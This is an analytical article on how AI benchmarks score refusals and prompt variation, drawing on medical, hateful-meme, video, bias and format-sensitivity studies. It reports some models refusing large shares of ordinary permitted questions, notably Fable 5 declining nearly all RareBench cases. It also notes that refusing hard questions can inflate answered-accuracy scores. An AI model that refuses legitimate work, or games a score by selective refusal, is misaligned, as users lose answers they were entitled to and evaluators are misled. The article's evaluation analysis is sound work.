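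Accepting all three responses hides why the model declined. Under the most forceful prompt, one model replied that it could not disclose the name on the badge because of privacy and security. This counted as correct, although the actual problem was that the name was illegible. Hallucination rates fell at some of the more forceful levels, and the researchers suggest that the pressure triggered refusals. The rates don't separate refusals of this kind from responses admitting that the detail was missing, so they can't show how much each contributed to the fall.

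A model that declined everything would score perfectly on Ghost-100, so evaluators also need questions that do have answers. KoNA, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, includes fully answerable questions about the same images, as well as partly answerable ones. One of these asks what lies on the ground in front of four elephants when the picture shows a different number. A good response corrects the number and still names the object, so a single label of "refused" or "answered" can't describe it. GPT-5 handled 63% of false assumptions correctly when they stood alone, but only 14% when the question also had an answerable part.

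### Raw accuracy, answered accuracy and the range between

Most benchmark questions do have an answer. For those, let C be the number of correct answers, R the number of refusals and N the number of questions. Then

raw accuracy = C / N

answered accuracy = C / (N − R)

Neither formula gives the score the model would have received if it had answered every question. That score must lie between C / N, if all its answers to the refused questions were wrong, and (C + R) / N, if they were all right. The range is R / N wide, which is the refusal rate.

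MedQA, a text-only set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, shows how far the figures can diverge. Fable 5 answered 1,015 of its 1,273 questions correctly and refused 222:

- raw accuracy: 1,015 / 1,273 = 79.7%
- answered accuracy: 1,015 / 1,051 = 96.6%
- upper bound: 1,237 / 1,273 = 97.2%

Accuracy on the answered questions equals the full-test score only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. The refusals were far from random. Questions from Step 1 of the exam, which covers basic science, made up 92.3% of the refusals but only 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. Based on these shares, the model refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest.

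Most of the refused questions were not hard for other models. Fable 5 missed 258 questions: it refused 222 and answered 36 wrongly. The three comparison models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5) all answered 215 of those 258 correctly. Because Fable 5 gave only 36 wrong answers, it must have refused at least 179 of the 215. If Opus 4.8 had taken over the refused questions, as Anthropic's documentation describes, the combined score would have been between 93.8% and 97.2%.

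The range is useless when a model refuses nearly everything. On RareBench, which asks for rare-disease diagnoses from written lists of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. It named the right disease first in 4 of the seven cases it answered, and one of the other answers was in a form the software couldn't read. Its accuracy was therefore 57% on answered cases, but its published score was 0.36% (4 of 1,122) and the upper bound is 99.7%.

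### Claude Fable 5 on medical images

Okonkwo and colleagues also used four image tests. MedXpertQA MM contains specialist exam questions with clinical images, PathVQA contains questions about tissue samples, and VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain questions about medical scans. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Test | Questions | Correct | Refused | Raw accuracy | Answered accuracy | Upper bound |
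|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA MM | 400 | 295 | 32 (8.0%) | 73.8% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| PathVQA | 171 | 29 | 71 (41.5%) | 17.0% | 29.0% | 58.5% |
| VQA-RAD | 179 | 82 | 0 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| SLAKE | 250 | 123 | 0 | 49.2% | 49.2% | 49.2% |

The paper reports 29.3% for answered accuracy on PathVQA, evidently because it left out one further response. With a range from 17.0% to 58.5%, the test shows little about how well Fable 5 understands tissue images. Strict scoring may also lower the PathVQA results. The software accepted an answer only if it matched the reference text or if either text contained the other, so a correct answer in different words would fail.

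The refusals didn't follow the same pattern on every test. On MedXpertQA MM, 62.5% of them fell on basic-science questions, against a comparison share of 13.6%. Refusals on MedQA were concentrated in a similar way. On PathVQA the group found no pattern, because Fable 5 refused plain descriptive questions as well as questions about disease.

Removing the instruction to act as a clinical support system did little to reduce refusals on RareBench, where Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases. Refusal rates ranged from 48.8% to 99.7% across the collections that supplied the cases. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they imply exactly 1,011 refusals in total, so they must come from the reworded one.

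The group put each question to the model once per prompt and tested only Fable 5, not later versions. A provider can change its filters without changing the model, so these refusal rates may be out of date.

### Whether Fable 5 leads once refusals are removed

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 equals or beats the other three models on every test once they exclude refusals. But they compare its accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on nearly all the questions, which is unfair if the refused questions were easier or harder than average. A fair comparison would use only the questions that all the models answered.

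The paper doesn't report that comparison, but its totals limit what the result could be. If a rival got K questions right overall, it got between K − R and K right among those that Fable 5 answered. The table applies this to the rival with the highest overall score on each test. For MedQA, the upper limit is K − 179, because every rival got the same 179 refused questions right.

| Test | Fable 5, answered questions | Strongest rival | Rival's possible range on the same questions |
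|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (text) | 96.6% | GPT-5 | 95.1% to 99.2% |
| PubMedQA (text) | 81.3% | Opus 4.6 | 70.8% to 95.8% |
| MedXpertQA Text | 66.1% | GPT-5 | 48.2% to 62.4% |
| MedXpertQA MM | 80.2% | GPT-5 | 64.4% to 73.1% |
| PathVQA | 29.0% | Opus 4.8 | 0% to 37.0% |

Fable 5 leads on both MedXpertQA tests even when its refusals count as wrong, so its lead there doesn't depend on which questions it refused. The paper's claim that excluding refusals moved Fable 5 from last place to first on every affected test is therefore wrong. The published figures aren't enough to determine which model leads on MedQA, PubMedQA and PathVQA, but Fable 5 does beat GPT-5 on PathVQA, where GPT-5 got only nine questions right in total.

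On the two scan tests, Fable 5 refused no questions and scored highest, but its confidence intervals overlap with those of Opus 4.8. The published SLAKE score for Opus 4.8, 47.0%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 250. It does match 109 correct out of 232, which is about what remains after excluding the 7% of questions that Opus refused. If refusals were excluded, counting them as wrong would lower the score to 43.6%.

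RareBench allows no useful comparison because Fable 5 answered almost none of its questions. The same problem arises whenever one model in a group refuses often, since each refusal removes a question from the set used to compare all the models.

### What each scoring policy measures

Some benchmarks divide every model's correct answers by the same number of questions, so a non-answer lowers the score as much as a wrong answer. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions and calculated accuracy over a fixed set of 12,484 questions, 2,579 of them with images. The published scores are consistent with a fixed number of questions. For example, on the picture questions for public health nurses, the scores of all 20 models that accept images are whole multiples of 1/36.

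A fixed count measures how often someone who puts these questions to the model will get a correct answer. It also prevents a model from improving its score by refusing hard questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and a new version refuses 30 of those 40. The new version gives no more correct answers, so raw accuracy stays at 60%, but answered accuracy rises to 86% (60 of 70).

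Answered accuracy instead measures how reliable the model's answers are when it gives them. The new version in this example is more reliable by this measure, and a user who can ask someone else about the refused questions may prefer it. Reporting refusals separately, as Okonkwo and colleagues do, also keeps readers from mistaking a change in refusal policy for a loss of knowledge. Judged by raw accuracy alone on MedQA, Fable 5 would seem to have much less medical knowledge than Opus 4.6, which scored 94.3%.

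A fixed count can also make refusals look like difficulty with images. Xun and colleagues asked each image question again without its images and sorted the results into four groups, according to whether the model was correct both times, only with the images, only without them, or neither time. They call the cases where the model was correct only without the images "image-induced errors". These include questions that the model answers correctly from the text alone but refuses to answer when the images are attached.

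### Hateful memes and long videos

Refusals tend to cluster on particular content, so leaving them out changes what a test measures. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked that model to classify memes as hateful or not. Of 487 usable responses, 144 were refusals, so 343 were actual classifications. But the paper's table of results "excluding refusals" adds up to 487:

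| Label of the meme | Counted as "not hateful" | Counted as "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 258 | 104 |
| Hateful | 12 | 113 |

An appendix explains the discrepancy. The software classified every refusal as "hateful", on the assumption that hateful content had triggered the safety filter. Of the 217 memes in the right-hand column, the model called only 73 hateful and refused to classify the other 144.

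The printed table gives an accuracy of 76.2%. If refusals counted as wrong, accuracy would be between 53.0% and 68.0%, depending on how many of the refused memes were hateful, which the paper doesn't report. The paper describes the model as too quick to flag harmless memes, but at least 31 of the 104 false alarms were refusals, and all 104 could have been.

Selvanayagam and Kurti also looked for what had triggered the refusals by resending the 144 images without the separate text. The model refused 72 of them again, and they attributed the other 72 refusals to the text. That doesn't follow, because they never sent the text alone. The trigger could have been the combination of image and text, or the original instruction to look for hate. The images that the model refused on their own included a picture of Adolf Hitler, but also a Pride parade and a popular meme of Leonardo DiCaprio. A test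 that drops refused memes no longer covers the full range a moderator would see.

Refusal rates can differ widely between models. *HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) has 12,976 multiple-choice questions about 500 first-person videos lasting 20 minutes to two hours. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 10,842 of them, a refusal rate of 16.45%, while the other models refused less than 0.4%. *HourVideo* mentions content filters and privacy concerns among the possible reasons.

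Gemini's reported accuracy of 37.3% covers only the questions it answered. Counting refusals as wrong lowers it to about 31%, and counting them as correct raises it to about 48%. Even at 31%, Gemini beats the next-best system in the main comparison, which scored 25.7%. Gemini answered no questions on 55 of the videos. At the average of 26 questions per video, those account for about two thirds of the missing answers. Each request also contained a batch of questions, so one refusal could remove several at once. An error estimate that treats the missing questions as independent would therefore be too small.

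### Refusal rates that differ between groups of people

Liao and colleagues showed generated pictures of people from five ethnic groups to six VLMs and asked open questions such as "Describe this person." Four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused often, at rates that varied by group.

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
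| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |

Each rate comes from 1,000 responses but only ten pictures, so one or two unusual pictures could shift it by several points. The gaps reportedly persisted in a check with ten real photographs per group. Some of these responses may also have been reasonable abstentions, because four of the ten prompts invited guesses about character, such as the person's personality, which can't be determined from a photograph. However, the gaps also appeared with the purely descriptive prompts.

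Many audits of bias discard refusals and compare only the remaining text, which can distort the results when refusal rates differ between groups. If a model usually describes White people but often refuses to describe Asian people, the comparison leaves out that unequal treatment.

Kashif and colleagues tested whether keeping the refusals would solve this. They gave three small models text prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused, declining 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans in the first of two sets. The researchers then scored all the responses with seven tools for measuring bias: two word lists, a classifier for toxic language and four language models acting as judges.

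None of the tools identified the difference in refusals. Most either didn't flag refusals or flagged nearly every response. One word list found 2.16 times as much biased language in answers about North Koreans, but including refusals lowered that ratio to 1.95. The group that the model refused more often therefore appeared to be treated more fairly. The other word list showed a larger gap with refusals included, but only because it contained "can", which the software found in "I can't".

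Each tool misses unequal refusal because it scores one response at a time, and the disparity shows up only when someone compares refusal rates between groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias in the answers. In their own example, though, prompts about North Korea might trigger caution about sanctions rather than prejudice about nationality.

### Bias tests built on harmless tasks

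Many bias tests for VLMs ask a model to judge a stranger from a photograph, for example to say whether the person is a chief executive or a secretary. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) sampled 300 prompts from each of four such tests and checked the responses by hand. The table shows refusal rates for three of the five models.

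| Test | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83% | 100% | 90% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% | 94% |
| VLA-gender | 97% | 98% | 90% |
| Pairs | 52% | 81% | 35% |
| The group's own tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it couldn't be used to compare groups. Many of these refusals were probably sensible, since one of the tests asks which of several people is most intelligent. But they leave too few answers to compare, and the remaining answers may come from the least sensitive prompts.

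To avoid refusals, Hirota and colleagues present the photograph as a picture of the user ("I've attached my photo") and then ask for something unrelated: a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a technical term, or the answer to an exam question. The people in the photographs vary in gender and race while the task stays the same. If the stories written for men contain more mechanics and those for women more nurses, the user's appearance has influenced the output.

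For the stories, the researchers measured how far the distribution of jobs and other traits departed from an equal split between demographic groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race. The 16 open models averaged about 35 for gender and 24 for race. Even an unbiased model would score somewhat above zero, because a limited number of stories rarely divides evenly.

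These tasks avoid missing answers by measuring a different kind of bias, which is whether a model treats its users differently. That may not predict how the model would judge a stranger in a photograph. Bias scores were almost unrelated even across the group's own three tasks, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. A low score on the new tasks therefore can't replace the answers that a model refused to give on the old ones.

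## How evaluators choose, vary and report prompts

An evaluator comparing several models can give them all the same prompt. Another option is to give each model its best prompt, found by experiment or taken from the developer's recommendations. A third is to run every model on a sample of prompts and report the average and spread of the scores. These methods estimate different quantities, so they can rank the same models differently.

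### Three policies on the same data

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) report the largest set of results that allows a direct comparison. They tested eight open models and two commercial ones on multiple-choice questions with 61 prompts, two of which were only for video. Their baseline prompt gives the question and options, then ends with "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly."

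The table shows how six of the models would score on MMStar under each policy. The fixed prompt is the baseline, and the best prompt is whichever of the 59 image prompts gave that model its highest score. The average is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the top and bottom 10% of scores. Ranks among all ten models are in brackets.

| Model | Fixed prompt | Best prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5% (1) | 69.6% (1) | 67.2% (1) |
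| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5% (2) | 63.1% (joint 3) | 61.6% (2) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 61.5% (3) | 61.7% (5) | 60.5% (3) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.0% (4) | 59.4% (6) | 55.6% (4) |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% (6) | 64.8% (2) | 55.5% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5% (8) | 63.1% (joint 3) | 53.3% (6) |

Testing with a fixed prompt estimates the accuracy a user would get with exactly that prompt. It needs only one run per question, but it favours models that the prompt happens to suit. Under this baseline, models must answer with a letter straight away, which puts GPT-4o and Gemini at a disadvantage because both do better when they can reason in writing first.

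The best-prompt policy estimates what a model can do once someone has found a good prompt for it. It favours models whose scores vary a lot between prompts and developers who have put more work into prompting. It also takes more compute as the number of candidate prompts grows. The figures in the table are slightly too high because the same questions were used to select the prompt and to measure accuracy. If six prompts were equally good and each score had an independent random error of about 2 points, the highest score would on average be about 2.5 points too high.

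Averaging over a sample of prompts estimates the accuracy of a prompt drawn at random from the list, so it favours models whose accuracy varies little between prompts, and the result depends on what is in the list. It can also require many model runs. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how faint a pattern could be before a model stopped reporting it. The study used 25 wordings of the question, 160 contrast levels and 10 images for each combination, a total of 40,000 runs per model for every pattern size.

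They reported the spread as well as the average, and found that the InternVL2.5 models changed their answers with the wording much more than LLaVA-1.5 did. A stable model isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always answered "yes" would be perfectly stable. Their prompts varied only the wording of a yes-or-no question, so the spread doesn't include the effects of image position or option labels.

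### What Promptception varied and found

The 61 prompts fall into 15 categories. Some concern the form of the prompt: option labels, layout, the position of the instruction, spelling and grammar errors, length, and the requested answer format. Others ask for step-by-step reasoning, add hints or doubts, name an audience, assign a role, warn against bias, or direct attention to the image or the question. The last three threaten penalties, offer rewards, or describe the task as a competition.

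The study used 1,500 questions from MMStar, 1,730 exam-style questions from MMMU-Pro and 4,000 questions about videos from MVBench. The commercial models were tested on only 100 of the videos, and two of the open models were tested only on MMStar. Scores from three repeated runs of the open models on MMStar had a standard deviation below 0.3 points, so random variation explains little of the results below.

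The largest effects of a small change in wording came from the answer instruction. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 52.7% when told to respond only with the letter and 66.2% when told to put the letter on the last line of its response. Gemini, the other commercial model, rose from 55.7% to 65.8%. With the same change, five of the six open models lost between 1.1 and 4.2 points, while the smallest one gained 4.1. The last-line version leaves room for reasoning, so the comparison measures the effect of limiting the response to one letter.

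GPT-4o's scores are not fully comparable with the other models' scores. Ismithdeen and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong but left out questions that GPT-4o refused for safety reasons. They also removed the dollar sign from GPT-4o's prompts, as in "$LETTER", because the model refused more often when a prompt contained one.

They give separate advice for open and commercial models:

| Topic | Open models | Commercial models |
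|---|---|---|
| Length | Keep the prompt short but clear | Length matters little |
| Layout | Label the question and options; avoid JSON, YAML and Markdown | Any layout works |
| Spelling and grammar | Errors lower accuracy | Errors matter little |
| Reasoning | Asking for steps doesn't help | Leave room for reasoning |
| Roles | Don't help | Good roles don't help, bad ones can do great harm |
| Penalties and rewards | Don't help | Can help |
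| Competition | Doesn't help | Lowers accuracy |
| Focus on the image | Helps | Lowers accuracy |

The data don't fully support some of this advice. The list of prompts gives two endings for the step-by-step prompts, one asking for only the answer letter and one asking for it on the last line. The open models apparently got the first, which would have stopped them from writing any steps. Their results with the last-line instruction are better evidence. Most of these models did slightly worse with that instruction, but it only permits reasoning without asking for it.

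The advice on penalties has a similar problem. GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMStar with the baseline and 57.3% to 59.7% with the four penalty prompts. But those prompts also ask for "Answer:" followed by the letter, and a prompt that asked for this format without a threat scored 57.8%. The answer format therefore accounts for most or all of the gain. The paper's own results also place the prompt for focusing open models on the image slightly below the baseline.

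The models date from 2024, so the specific recommendations may not apply to current models. An evaluator can still use the method to find out what suits a newer model.

### Changes that keep the question the same

Changing the prompt measures format sensitivity only if the right answer, the available information and the task stay the same. Many of Promptception's prompts don't meet this condition. One asks the model to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes. Gemini followed the instruction, and its accuracy on MMStar fell from 51.5% to 20.1%. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 60.1%, but this doesn't show that it is more robust, because it may have ignored the role.

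Another prompt adds three answer options, including "Not sure" and one for insufficient evidence. The open model Molmo often chose them, and because these answers were marked wrong, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 34.1%. The drop measures how readily Molmo abstains. Other prompts contain misleading hints, such as a claim that the answer to 70% of similar questions was C.

Eleven of the prompts clearly change only the format. Three vary the style of option label, two add headings, two vary the position of the instruction, and four have faulty spelling, word order, capitals or punctuation. The table shows the gap between each model's highest and lowest MMStar scores, both over all 59 prompts and over these eleven.

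| Model | Gap over all 59 prompts | Gap over 11 format changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.0 points | 4.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 points | 2.8 points |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 22.6 points | 5.2 points |
| Molmo-7B | 22.6 points | 3.4 points |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 10.1 points | 2.3 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |

The paper concludes that commercial models are more sensitive to prompts than open ones. But on these eleven prompts, the two commercial models fall within the eight open models' range of 1.2 to 5.2 points. Much of the difference in the full set therefore comes from how closely a model follows instructions that change the task. The eleven prompts don't include placing the image after the question or using numbers as labels, changes that can cause much larger losses.

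### PARC and the changes that do most harm

In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models with 11 variations of the text or image, some of which keep the right answer while others change it. Six of their seven test sets show two images and ask for a comparison, such as which animal has longer fur, and the seventh is MMBench.

Changing the right answer can also change how easy it is to guess. If a question has three options and one right answer, adding "not" usually leaves two right answers, and the chance of guessing one rises from 33% to 67%. On MMBench, models appeared to do better on negated questions until the researchers corrected for this. For scores above chance, the correction is

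calibrated accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

so 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. The table gives calibrated averages over all the models. Consistency is how often the answer stayed the same when it should have, or changed when it should have, again with 0 for guessing.

| Change | Right answer | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.49 | – |
| Question rewritten as an instruction | Same | 0.46 | 0.78 |
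| Shorter question | Same | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Longer question | Same | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Blurred image | Same | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Brightened image | Same | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | Same | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| "Not" added | Changes | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| "Less" instead of "more" | Changes | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Opposite word, such as "shorter" for "longer" | Changes | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The two images swapped | Changes | 0.53 | 0.46 |
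| Correct image replaced by a wrong one | Changes | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Swapping words for their opposites and replacing images lowered accuracy the most, but neither result shows sensitivity to format. A model that answers "Which animal has shorter fur?" as if it said "longer" gets the question's meaning wrong, and a replaced image creates a new comparison, which may be harder. Even blurring and brightening can remove details needed to answer. The three rewordings isolate format best, and they lowered calibrated accuracy by 0.03 to 0.07, or about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points on a two-option test.

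PARC also combines accuracy with certainty in a reliability score. For each question, the software forms a set of likely answers that should contain the right one about 90% of the time. Certainty is 1 when the set has one answer and 0 when it includes every option. With accuracy a and chance level c, the score is

reliability = (2aᵐ − 1) × certainty, where m = log 2 / log(1/c)

For a four-option test, c is 0.25 and m is 0.5. A model with 64% accuracy and a certainty of 0.8 scores (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = 0.48. A positive score is a lower limit for both components, so here certainty and calibrated accuracy (0.52) must both be at least 0.48. A negative score means the model is confident and worse than chance.

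InternVL2-40B had the highest average reliability score, at 0.40. Larger models did better within a family, but the family mattered more than size. The 2-billion-parameter InternVL2 scored 0.17, almost the same as the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 (0.18). Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that carefully selected training data explains the family differences, although they didn't know how much data InternVL2 used. Evaluators can't calculate the reliability score for many commercial models because it requires the model's answer probabilities.

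### What test software does by default

Many evaluators leave the choice of prompt to their software. *VHELM* uses a fixed prompt and the same settings for all models. It gives no worked examples, because most lay people use models without them. It draws at most 1,000 questions from each test. Most tests are scored by exact matching, which gives no credit for refusals or unreadable answers, but the safety test measures the share of toxic responses, so a refusal there counts in the model's favour.

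One result in *VHELM* shows that a fixed prompt with strict matching can produce a very misleading score. The 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS scored 72.9% on POPE's yes-or-no questions but only 0.1% on VQAv2. A model that recognizes objects that well should answer more than one VQAv2 question in a thousand, so the low score must mostly reflect the form of its answers. *VHELM* publishes every prompt and response, so others can check such cases and rescore the responses.

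LMMs-Eval, a widely used open-source package, keeps the settings for each test in a configuration file. According to its *Task Configuration*, the model writes text by default, but a test can compare probabilities instead. Most files should also carry a version number, but this doesn't fully identify a run, because the *User Guide* describes command-line options that set the number of worked examples and the generation settings. The project's LMMs-Eval introduction warns that single accuracy figures don't show whether a gain is real or random.

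VLMEvalKit, another open-source package, is closer to the best-prompt policy. Each model's code can replace a test's default prompt with its own, and the package can extract answers by exact matching or with a language model. EvalScope's *VLM Benchmarks* lists the prompt template for each test. Under its template for CMMU, a set of Chinese exam questions, the model must reason step by step and then answer on the last line. In Promptception, this kind of instruction raised GPT-4o's score by 13.5 points.

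Scores on the same test may therefore not be comparable across packages. A report should name the package, its version and any settings the evaluator changed, and print the prompt.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks, for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

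The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, gave more specific advice on prompts in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says evaluators should always score every model by the same criteria. They should also keep the prompt constant when comparing how models handle that particular prompt, but they may need to adapt it to find out what a model is capable of, because a poor result with an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

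Evaluators who adjust a prompt over several rounds should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance covers language models in general and has no rules for image position or blank-image controls.

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, uses generalized linear mixed models to analyze the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. This type of regression can estimate the difficulty of each question along with an AI model's accuracy, and it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. An evaluator could add a term for prompt format, as Rosenthal and colleagues did in their simpler regression.

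NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, beginning with VLMs, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden questions should also make it harder for developers to tune a prompt on the test.

### A protocol for a 1,000-question test

Circular evaluation runs each four-option question four times. Using it on 1,000 such image questions in all 48 of Rosenthal and colleagues' formats would take 4 × 48 × 1,000 = 192,000 runs per model. *VHELM* used about 42,000 runs per model across all its tests (915,000 for 22 models).

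To reduce the number of model runs, evaluators can run one main format on every question and most of the checks on a random subset of 200 questions. The main format should put the image first, label the options with uppercase letters, and ask for the letter only.

| Run | Questions | Runs | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main format | 1,000 | 1,000 | Nothing alone; it gives the main score |
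| Main format again, unchanged | 200 | 200 | Random variation as the reason answers change |
| Five other formats | 200 | 1,000 | A score that depends heavily on the main format |
| Three more rotations of the options | 200 | 600 | A score that depends on where the right answers are listed |
| No image | 1,000 | 1,000 | A high score from the text alone |
| Blank image of the same size | 200 | 200 | An effect of attaching any image at all |

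This design takes 4,000 runs in total, as many as circular evaluation needs for a single format. If an average prompt has 2,370 tokens, as in Abhinandan and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-VL, the full design would use about 455 million input tokens. This one would use about 7 million, which is less than 4,000 times 2,370 because the runs without an image are very short.

The five other formats should be ones that people use. A reasonable set would include one that puts the question before the image, one that writes the labels as "(A)", one that uses numbers as labels, one that places the instruction first, and one that follows the developer's recommended prompt. Each differs from the main format in as few ways as possible, so that the evaluator can tell what caused a change in the results. This design will miss some harmful combinations, such as the double brackets and commas that LLaVA-OneVision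 couldn't handle together.

For every run, the evaluator saves the full string of tokens that reached the model, including the position of the image. This requires no extra runs, and it lets the evaluator check whether a template moved the image or a stray space appeared before an option letter. Commercial services usually don't reveal this string, so the evaluator saves the request, the response, the stop reason, the model version and the date instead.

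The evaluator then counts the correct, wrong and unreadable answers, refusals, abstentions, provider blocks and technical errors in each run. If the "(A)" format produces 30 fewer correct answers and 30 more unreadable ones, the parser is the likely cause, and the evaluator can rescore the saved responses with a better parser. The no-image and blank-image runs need the same counts, because abstaining is the right response to many of those questions.

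McNemar's test compares each format with the main one on the same 200 questions. With five comparisons, a stricter threshold of p = 0.01 limits false alarms. Suppose putting the question first changes 20 results, 17 from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 7 points, and the p-value is 0.003. A split of 16 to 4 would miss the threshold (p = 0.012), so a test on 200 questions can easily miss effects of a few points. When a format reaches the threshold, the evaluator should run it on the other 800 questions to get a fresh estimate of the effect's size.

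The subset also gives an estimate of the average over all six formats. If d₁ to d₅ are the differences from the main format on the 200 questions, then

average accuracy ≈ main accuracy + (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / 6

If the main prompt scores 74% and five variants differ from it by −7, −1, 0, +1 and −2 points, the average of all six results is 72.5%. The report should give this average with the six results, since the average alone would hide the 7-point loss. It should report the other runs the same way. For example, if the model scores 45% without an image, the image accounts for at most 29 of the 74 points.

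### Unused formats and unequal effort

Averages over long lists of artificial prompts can fairly be criticized for describing no real situation, since nobody uses most of the prompts. Phi-3.5's average over Rosenthal and colleagues' formats, for example, depends heavily on whether the list includes numeric labels. Neither average is the true accuracy, because there is no natural population of prompts to average over. A trimmed mean removes extreme results whether they come from a silly prompt or a common one.

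The objection is weaker when the sample consists of software defaults, developers' recommendations and prompts from real applications. Even then, the individual results matter more than the average, because readers can look up the result for the format closest to their own. An evaluator testing one application with a settled prompt needs to test only that prompt.

Tuning a prompt for each model rewards effort if one developer tries 500 prompts and another tries five. A fixed prompt doesn't remove this advantage, because a developer may have trained its model on that format. Effort spent on training is much harder to see.

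The best-prompt policy is fairer if the evaluator tries the same candidate prompts, plus each developer's recommended prompt, on the same 200 questions for every model. The evaluator then picks the best prompt for each model and scores it on the other 800 questions. Reporting the fixed-prompt score next to this one shows how much the choice of prompt added. On MMStar, the difference would have been about 11 points for GPT-4o and almost nothing for LLaVA-OneVision.
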